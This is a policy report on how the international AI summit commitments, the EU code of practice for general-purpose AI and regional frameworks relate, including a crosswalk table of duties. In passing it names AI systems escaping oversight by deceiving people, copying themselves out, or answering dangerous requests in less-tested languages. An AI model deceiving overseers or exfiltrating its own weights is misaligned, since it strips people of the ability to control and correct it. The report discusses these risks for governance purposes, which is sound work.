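# How the AI summit commitments, the EU code for general-purpose AI and regional AI frameworks fit together

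## The summits, the EU code and the regional frameworks

Since 2023 governments have been trying to settle how companies should handle the risks of the most capable AI systems. The best-known effort is a series of international summits, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Governments endorsed a joint text at each summit, and AI companies made their own pledges at Seoul and New Delhi. Over the same years the European Union passed the AI Act, and independent experts wrote a code of practice that AI companies can sign to show that they obey part of the Act. Regional bodies elsewhere issued guides, strategies and a treaty.

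Nobody designed these instruments as a set, and the table shows how unlike they are.

| Instrument | Date | Who adopted it | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago Declaration | October 2023 | Latin American and Caribbean governments | States | Political declaration |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Mainly states | Political declaration |
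| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance | 2024 | Member states of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Both | Voluntary guidance |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 10 countries (Declaration) and 27 (Statement), each with the EU | Mainly states | Political declarations |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies; others joined later | Companies | Voluntary pledge |
| AI Act | 2024, amended July 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Mainly companies that build or use AI | Binding law |
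| African Union AI strategy | August 2024 | African Union | States | Non-binding strategy |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | 21 signatories by June 2026 | States and the EU | Treaty; binds those that ratify, once in force |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 62 signatories | Mainly states | Political declaration |
| EU code | July 2025 | 13 independent experts wrote it; the European Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate | Companies | Voluntary to sign, tied to the AI Act |
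| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Mainly states | Political declaration |
| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | AI companies | Companies | Voluntary pledge |

A different group of governments has endorsed each summit text. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both China and the United States. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune counted 88 endorsers when the summit closed, but the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92.

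The table has no row for the Arab world because the region has a coordinating body rather than a framework. An Arab AI Council coordinates initiatives across Arab states but has no enforcement power, according to *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft discussion paper from the Policy Network on AI, a group attached to the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

### Four terms

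The summits and the EU use different terms for what are often the same models. The summits' term is *frontier AI*. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, defines it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Bletchley definition was a little wider and included some narrow systems with equally dangerous capabilities.

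The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the AI Act's term *general-purpose AI model* as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Such a model need not be near the frontier. The same article defines *systemic risk* as the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable of these models, for instance harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers of models that carry this risk have extra duties.

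A *safety framework* is a document in which a company explains how it assesses severe risks, what level of risk it will not accept (a *risk threshold*) and what it does when a model comes close to that level. The companies at Seoul each promised to publish one before the Paris summit.

### Degrees of legal force

The simplest way to sort the instruments is to ask what happens to someone who ignores them.

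A political declaration, such as the one from Bletchley, creates no legal obligations. The governments there resolved to cooperate on identifying frontier risks and to build policies in response, while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The Council of the European Union classed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument" when it prepared the EU's approval in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

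The Seoul commitments are a **company pledge**, and they are more demanding than the declarations. In the extreme case, a company undertakes not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot bring the risks below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. No authority can force a company to keep its pledge. A company that breaks it faces only embarrassment and any pressure from its customers and governments.

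**Regional guidance** such as the ASEAN Guide can have quite different effects in neighbouring countries, depending on what each country does with it. The Policy Network on AI points out that Singapore has made its data protection commission a key AI regulator, whereas Malaysia and Thailand rely on whichever existing agency covers the matter.

The EU code is a code of practice tied to a law, the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to every provider. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board found the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign can point to the code when the regulator asks how they meet the Act, while others have to find some other proof. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the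 chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Act is a statute, so it applies without anyone having to sign it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had its full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. An amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as CV-sorting software. The law firm Heuking (2026) noted that it did not change the provisions on general-purpose models.

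The last instrument is a **treaty**, the Framework Convention on AI, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, a month after the EU ratified. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and a further wait of about three months. The treaty is a formal commitment between states, but a company training a large model has more to fear from the statute, because the AI Office can act against the company directly.

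### What interoperability means

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), republished by the Australian Government, the governments recognised "the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks" but did not define interoperability. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, distinguishes two kinds. Technical interoperability is the ability of systems from different companies to connect and exchange data. Regulatory interoperability is intentional overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries write the same technical standard into their laws.

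The kind of interoperability at issue between the summits, the EU and the regions is regulatory. For the people who have to comply, it is the degree to which work done to satisfy one framework can be understood, relied on or accepted under another, even though the frameworks differ.

The last condition matters because governments will not agree on identical laws. Faveri and colleagues illustrate it with the standard shipping container. Countries have different rules about which side of the road a lorry drives on, how fast it may go and what it may carry, but containers still cross their borders because no country insists on a size that other countries' ships and railways can't carry. They concede that AI is less simple. The difficulty is serious, because no instrument can measure how much help a model would give someone building a biological weapon as easily as a tape measure can check a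 container.

Interoperability also comes in degrees, and using the same word for all of them causes much confusion. Suppose a company has tested a model for that danger and written up the results under its Seoul safety framework.

- **Comparison.** An official at the AI Office can lay the company's document beside the EU code and see which requirements it already meets and which it does not. Nobody's obligations change. Singapore and the United States did something of the kind when they mapped Singapore's AI Verify testing framework against the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST.
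- **Reliance.** The AI Office takes test results that another government's institute produced and counts them as evidence, but still reaches its own verdict. For this it has to trust the other institute's methods and be allowed to see the results. The governments at Seoul named the exchange or joint creation of evaluations among the steps they might take.
- **Acceptance.** The AI Office takes the other authority's *verdict* in place of its own. The usual legal form is a mutual recognition agreement.

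Each step requires a government to give up more control than the one before, so success at comparison is weak evidence that acceptance will follow. Faveri and colleagues list mutual recognition of national risk assessments among the purposes of the International Network, the group of government AI testing bodies formed after Seoul. Most of these bodies, however, began as research and testing institutes. Brookings observed before the Paris summit, in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, that they were not regulators. An institute that issues no binding decisions can give a foreign regulator evidence, but no decision to accept.

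Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". This wording is enough to justify comparison with those approaches, but it is hard to read as an obligation to rely on anyone else's tests, let alone their decisions.

### Why it matters

The most immediate reason is duplicated work. Of the 16 companies that first accepted the Seoul commitments, eight have signed the whole EU code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A ninth, xAI, has signed one chapter. All nine have therefore made promises about severe risks in two documents, drafted by different people for different readers. If both require the same tests in different formats, staff will spend time reformatting documents that they could have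 spent examining models.

Faveri and colleagues argue that conflicting AI rules burden small firms most, because large firms can afford to build separately for each market. They cite mobile telephony in the 1990s, when two incompatible network standards suited Qualcomm and Nokia well enough but shut out smaller handset makers. The argument is plausible but weaker for frontier models, whose developers are mostly large or well funded. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the report, and Google is one of the nine companies that would save money. The report's figures for growth in digital trade, between 11% and 44%, come from work on digital trade rules in general and do not measure the cost of conflicting AI rules.

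Gaps between regimes may be the more serious problem for safety. Seven of the original Seoul companies, including Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, are not listed as signatories of the EU code. The AI Act still binds them if they put general-purpose models on the EU market. Where no such law applies, the Seoul pledge may be the only commitment in place, and it covers only companies that chose to make it. The Policy Network on AI found many regional and multilateral frameworks but no global one to coordinate them. It also noted that large parts of the world, mostly in the Global South, had been absent from the discussions.

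Each summit also tends to start afresh, because it has a new host and the host picks the subject. The ministers at Seoul planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk in time for Paris. The French hosts organised their summit around five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Risk thresholds could have fitted under trust, but they were no longer the purpose of the meeting. Faveri and colleagues note that the Paris statement had no specific follow-up mechanisms or measurable benchmarks. A year later, the New Delhi Declaration did not refer to Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

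Brookings had called the summit process "somewhat fragile" even before Paris, mainly because it depended on who won the next elections. Summit promises have no law behind them, so they depend on the next host remembering them. Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss communications office's page *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported.

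## What governments and companies agreed at the four summits

Governments endorsed one declaration at Bletchley, three linked texts at Seoul, and one text each in Paris and New Delhi. From the first summit to the fourth, the number of endorsers tripled, the promises became vaguer, and the main subject changed from severe risk to access. Company promises changed in a similar way, from eight about severe risks at Seoul to two at New Delhi about how people use AI and how well it works in different languages.

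### Bletchley: naming the danger

The main achievement at Bletchley was an agreement that the most capable AI models pose risks. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 28 governments and the EU warned that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also about losing control of systems that do not do what people want. They said the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

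The governments promised much less than this diagnosis might suggest. They agreed to identify the risks they had in common, build a shared body of evidence about them, and support an international network of safety research. Each would develop its own policies, which could include more openness from developers, better safety tests and more expertise inside government. They also agreed to meet again in 2024, which was the only commitment with a date.

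The governments also made only light demands of companies. They said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not specify how much to disclose or to whom.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with AI developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. China did not join this agreement, which dealt most directly with the models themselves, although China and the United States first signed the same text at this summit.

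### Seoul: three texts in two days

The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which has the Seoul Statement of Intent as an annex, on 21 May 2024. A larger group adopted the Ministerial Statement the next day. The Australian Government published all three documents together.

The leaders wrote that they were building on Bletchley, and they kept its concern with safety, but they now called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The Bletchley text was mostly about risk, though it had passages on developing countries and the digital divide. Once the three goals had equal rank, a later host could lead with innovation or inclusion and still claim, with some justification, to be continuing the series.

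The leaders supported creating and expanding AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and wanted the institutes to cooperate. They continued to back the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. They also "noted" the companies' Seoul commitments, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledged that the commitments existed without taking responsibility for them.

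The Statement of Intent is more practical. Its signatories listed ways in which they might work together:

- share information about what models can do and where they fail;
- monitor harms and safety incidents;
- exchange evaluations and data sets, or create them jointly;
- promote international standards;
- form an international network to speed up the science of AI safety.

The first three items follow the words "may include", and most of the exchanges apply only "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", so a government could do none of them without breaking its commitments.

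The ministers were more specific about severe risks than any other group at the four summits. They said a model might give meaningful help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They accepted that governments had a role in setting rules for frontier models in their own countries and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit.

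Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed this statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are not on the Seoul list, and Mexico and New Zealand are new to it. China's absence matters most because Chinese companies also build the kind of models the ministers were discussing.

### Paris: severe risks fade

The Paris statement of February 2025 set out six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI; innovation without too much market concentration; good effects on jobs; sustainability; and better coordination of international governance. The signatories also announced a platform for public-interest AI projects and discussed AI's energy use.

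In the statement, the governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and acknowledged the voluntary commitments made there. The statement has no equivalent of the Seoul ministers' paragraphs on weapons and on models that evade oversight. The governments still listed safety as a general quality that AI should have, alongside being ethical and inclusive, but they made no new commitments on frontier models.

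China and India signed. The United States refused because it objected to heavy regulation, and the United Kingdom refused because it wanted more on global governance and national security. Britain had started the series fifteen months earlier, so its refusal was awkward. It also shows that the summits lost a supporter that cared about their original subject when they changed it.

### New Delhi: access takes over

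The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "risk" 18 times, counting compounds such as "risk-based". The New Delhi Declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". Word counts are crude, and the New Delhi text is shorter, but the difference is too large to be an accident of drafting.

The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Only the third is close to the original purpose of the summits. Under that heading, the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They called for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects", but gave no examples and did not mention the biological weapons and deceptive models that ministers had raised in Seoul.

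Under most headings, the governments took note of something that India's working groups had prepared:

| Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Examples of successful uses that other regions can copy |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Research capacity shared between institutions |

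The other products include principles for retraining workers and a playbook on AI infrastructure. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The governments only took note of the charter, as a voluntary and non-binding framework, and a country that endorsed the declaration did not commit to supplying anyone with computing power. This can get lost in summaries. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, for example, describes the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access.

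The nearest thing to a link with the earlier summits is a promise to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", which could refer to the Seoul commitments, the work of the UN or almost anything else. The governments at New Delhi did not withdraw their Seoul undertakings, so these formally still stand. But nobody reaffirmed them either, and a political promise is unlikely to influence anyone for long once its makers stop mentioning it.

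The number of endorsers kept rising after the summit, so published counts differ. The National (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations. Two days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The ministry's latest list also includes Colombia, bringing the total to 92 countries and organisations. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text in 2023, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

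### Was the change of subject a good idea?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to its real-world impact at New Delhi. The best argument for this shift is that most countries have no company building frontier models. For them, the question of when Google or OpenAI should halt a training run is remote, while poor connections and models that barely work in the local language are daily problems. If the summits ignore those problems, they will struggle to keep these governments involved, and the governments will then have no say on severe risks either.

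Supporters can also point out that the United States, which refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi one, as did China. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also called for collective solutions to AI's risks and for human safety and dignity to be at the heart of AI, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

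*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a more dismissive version of the argument, calling the old agenda "theoretical hazards". This goes too far. The Seoul ministers admitted that they needed more data on some of the risks, particularly from models that act on their own, but they concluded that governments should take precautions while collecting it.

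Critics doubt that the signatures are worth much. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab found "gaping silences" in the declaration and questioned whether its promises would end up as "largely ceremonial footnotes" to the UN's talks on AI governance. The list of endorsers supports this suspicion, because it includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. Governments that are at war or close to it can agree on a text if it requires nothing of them. The Asia Group reported that the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, spoke at the summit about rejecting global governance of AI, a position compatible with endorsing the declaration.

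The computer scientist Stuart Russell was slightly less critical. He told AFP that the declaration's commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that there were any at all (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). He wanted countries to build on them with binding law.

The case for adding access to the agenda therefore seems strong both to governments that follow others on AI and to the frontier powers, but it doesn't justify removing severe risk. One sentence reaffirming the Seoul undertakings would have taken nothing away from the seven themes. It might have led some countries, perhaps including the United States, not to sign, and the hosts may have been unwilling to accept that. Wider access also makes the older questions about severe risk more pressing, because a country that adopts foreign models on a large scale is also exposed to their failures.

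### The eight Seoul commitments

The companies' pledges at Seoul are far more exact than anything the governments signed. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024:

- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics;
- from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute;
- Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China.

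Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025). This brought the total to 20 companies. Three are Chinese, although China's government signed none of the Seoul texts.

The commitments in the copy held by AGORA are as follows.

- **I.** The company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life. It must do so before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside evaluations, for example from its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters.
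- **II.** It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close its models are. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples. Trusted outsiders should have a say, and the thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements that the home government has joined.
- **III.** It explains how it will choose and apply safeguards. These include changing the model's behaviour and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
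- **IV.** It sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, if no safeguard can achieve this, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** It keeps investing in its ability to do all of the above, and takes account of new science, good practice and international standards.
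- **VI.** It puts people and money behind the first five commitments, with clear internal responsibilities.
- **VII.** It tells the public how it is carrying out the commitments. It may hold back information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do far more harm to the company than good to society. It should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government.
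- **VIII.** It explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its safety framework and whether it follows that framework.

The companies also affirmed existing good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

In Commitment IV, the central commitment in the document, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. The UK government put it near the top of its announcement and noted that companies from China and the UAE had accepted it too. Suppose a company has decided that a model must not give an amateur serious help in producing a dangerous virus, and its tests find that a new model does. The company then trains the model to refuse these requests and adds a filter to catch what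 gets through. It may release the model only if it concludes that the remaining risk is below its threshold.

This does constrain the company, but the company also sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filter is good enough. Under commitment I, it should consider outside results "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to obtain any. Under commitment VIII, a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

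The promise not to *develop* a dangerous model has a further weakness. A company usually learns what a model can do by testing it, which it can't do until there is something to test. To keep the promise, the company has to assess the model before or during training, the stage where commitment I leaves the most discretion. A company that tests only after training can still decline to release the model, but it has already developed it, and somebody could steal the weights.

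### The two New Delhi commitments

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group names 11 of the companies that made them. Seven had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian developers that did not sign at Seoul.

Under the first commitment, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies will develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the world economy and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. Global Government Forum quotes the purpose as to "generate evidence that supports policymaking". Such data could help governments plan for changes in employment, since they depend heavily on what AI companies choose to reveal about their customers. But the companies still decide what to measure, and they have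 an interest in figures that make adoption look fast and beneficial.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes the second commitment as a recognition that companies need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

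The two commitments, as these accounts describe them, do not refer to Seoul. According to The Asia Group, the companies will report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is part of the G7's process rather than the summits' own. The commitments repeat none of the eight Seoul promises, set no thresholds, and specify no circumstances in which a company would hold a model back. NewKerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit* reported that Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed them at an event that evening but said they "do not yet address the hard questions".

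The language commitment may nevertheless be more relevant to severe risk than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that attackers do not all work in English. Companies do most of their safety training in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language with less training data. English-only tests can also miss knowledge a model learned from sources in other languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or so languages, and tests for weapons and advanced cyberattacks are especially likely to be in English.

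A company could run its tests for biological and cyber risks in more languages, count the results towards its risk assessment under Seoul commitment I, and report the same work as progress under the New Delhi commitment. The published descriptions of that commitment don't require this, so the company could instead test whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Telugu, which is worthwhile but has no bearing on risk thresholds.

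Companies could technically meet the language commitment just by translating English tests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment a "massive step forward" but fear it will become a box-checking exercise. For example, tuberculosis is much more common in India than in the West, so a translated American health test may leave out what Indian patients want to know. They want local experts to help write the tests, evaluators to be independent of the companies, and detailed results to be published regularly. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that translation is not enough, but it wants companies to keep test questions on the most dangerous subjects private because the questions themselves can contain hazardous information.

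### Did the companies keep their promises?

At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough given this record, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Those agreements include an undertaking to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, but no firm promise of access before release.

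Companies did better on the Seoul promise that was easiest to check, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list included published policies from at least 11 companies. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The eleventh, Magic, had signed only in February.

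At least ten of the 16 original signatories published frameworks, a respectable result for a pledge with no penalty. The pledge does not deserve credit for all ten, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The other seven original signatories on the list published theirs afterwards. Some of them might have done so anyway, but it is hard to believe that Naver, G42 and Amazon would all have published within nine months without a common deadline.

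Publishing a framework is also only the start of compliance. Outsiders can check whether it contains the thresholds, explanations and examples that commitment II requires. It is much harder for them to tell whether the company follows the framework when a profitable model comes close to a threshold, because commitment VII allows the company to withhold sensitive details.

Companies also revise their frameworks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already updated theirs by the time of METR's list. The Seoul text permits both stricter and weaker revisions if the company publishes its reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold just before its next model reaches it, explain the decision in a blog post, and technically keep its promise. Anyone judging whether companies have kept their commitments has to compare successive versions of each framework, because counting the companies that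 have one would not show these changes.

The New Delhi companies have until the Geneva summit in June 2027 to publish their findings on how people use AI.

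## How the EU code turns similar promises into duties backed by law

At Seoul, companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for them and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The safety chapter of the EU code contains much the same commitments, usually in more detail. The important difference is that the code is backed by the AI Act, which lets a regulator demand documents, test a model, order it off the European market and fine its maker.

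### From the Act to the code

The legal route has five steps.

1. The AI Act sets the duties. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
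2. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which fill in the detail. Article 55 is too short to tell a company how to run its tests or what to put in a report.
3. A provider signs the code by sending a form to the AI Office.
4. The AI Office judges whether the provider complies with the Act by checking whether it does what it undertook to do in the code. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in return.
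5. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties, and must show the AI Office by other adequate means that it meets them.

Signing the code does not protect a company from prosecution. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could find that a company followed every measure and still broke the Act, for instance because its tests missed an obvious danger.

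The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code, so a signatory that skipped a measure could argue that it had met Article 55 in some other way. That argument would be awkward for a company that had agreed to the measure. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

The code is voluntary, but it has become a benchmark even for companies that have not signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

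The code's three chapters vary in how many providers they cover. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting models, and the Copyright chapter sets out practical ways to comply with EU copyright law. Both relate to Article 53, so they matter to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, which overlaps with the Seoul commitments, relates to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

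### The ten safety commitments

The safety chapter has ten commitments, which the authors break down into numbered measures.

1. Signatories write a safety framework. It describes the tests they run during development, the levels of risk they distinguish and the safeguards each level calls for. They also have to forecast when one of their models will pass the highest level that any of them has reached so far. They review the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they are not following it.
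2. They identify the systemic risks of each model. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it might come about.
3. They analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate". They keep monitoring the model after release, partly by giving independent researchers free access to it.
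4. They decide whether the risks are acceptable, and carry on only if they are.
5. They add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its output or releasing it first to vetted users. The safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to get round them.
6. They protect the model from theft. The defences must take account of outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also cover insiders, who include AI models that try to copy themselves out. Companies need not protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.
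7. They send the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out why they consider the risks acceptable and includes the test results.
8. They make named parts of the company responsible for risk and give them enough staff, money and computing power.
9. They report serious incidents to the AI Office, with a first report due within two to 15 days depending on the harm.
10. They keep records for at least ten years after release, and publish summaries of the framework and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks.

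Commitment 8 is unusually specific about company structure. A company can consider the commitment fulfilled if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and a senior executive who does not run research or products monitors it. This is meant to separate the person who checks the model from the person who wants to sell it. Samwald and colleagues also list signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities.

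Small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways, for example with less detailed Model Reports.

### Seoul and the code side by side

The crosswalk below is a table that matches each Seoul commitment, as AGORA reproduces it, to the nearest requirement in the code's safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues. "Stricter" means the code demands more of a company than the Seoul commitments do. Some Seoul commitments take up two or three rows because the code is stricter on one part and weaker on another.

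| Seoul commitment | Nearest part of the code | The code is | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout the model's life | Measure 1.2, Commitments 2 and 3 | Stricter | Tests at set points in development and a full assessment before release |
| I. Consider outside evaluations | Appendix 3.5 | Stricter | Qualified independent testers must evaluate the model, with two exceptions |
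| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Measure 4.1 | Stricter | Risk levels must be measurable, and the company adds a safety margin |
| II. Take advice on thresholds and fit them to international agreements | None | Absent | No duty to consult the home government or anyone else |
| III. Explain the safeguards | Measure 1.1(2)(b), Commitments 5 and 6 | Stricter | The company must also put them in place, with a long list for security |
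| IV. Continue only if risk stays below the threshold | Measure 4.2 | Same | The company still makes the decision |
| V. Keep improving risk assessment | Measure 1.3 | Stricter | Yearly review against the state of the art |
| V. Contribute to good practice and standards | Recitals (e) and (f) | Weaker | The preamble encourages it, but no measure requires it |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Commitment 8 | Stricter | Duties at each level of the company |
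| VII. Inform the public | Measure 10.2 | Weaker | Summaries only, and only where necessary |
| VII. Share more with trusted actors | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | Stricter | The AI Office receives the full documents |
| VII. Share more with the home government | None | Absent | The AI Office takes its place |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Measure 1.1(2)(d) | Same | A company may answer that they have no say in its decision |

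The code also has two large elements that the Seoul commitments lack, the duty to report serious incidents and the Model Report. The safety chapter leaves out some of the good practices that companies affirmed at Seoul, such as using frontier AI to tackle the world's greatest challenges. It also leaves out helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, which Article 50 of the AI Act covers separately.

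The most important row covers Seoul commitment IV, the promise to stop. In the earlier example, a company's new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, that company makes nearly the same promise as at Seoul, and the code specifies that it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on sale. In both cases, the company sets the risk limit and judges whether its model exceeds it.

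The difference is that the code lets the AI Office check the company's reasoning. The company must have defined measurable risk levels and allowed for the chance that its tests underestimated the model or that users will defeat the filter. It sends the AI Office its justification and all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for many more samples.

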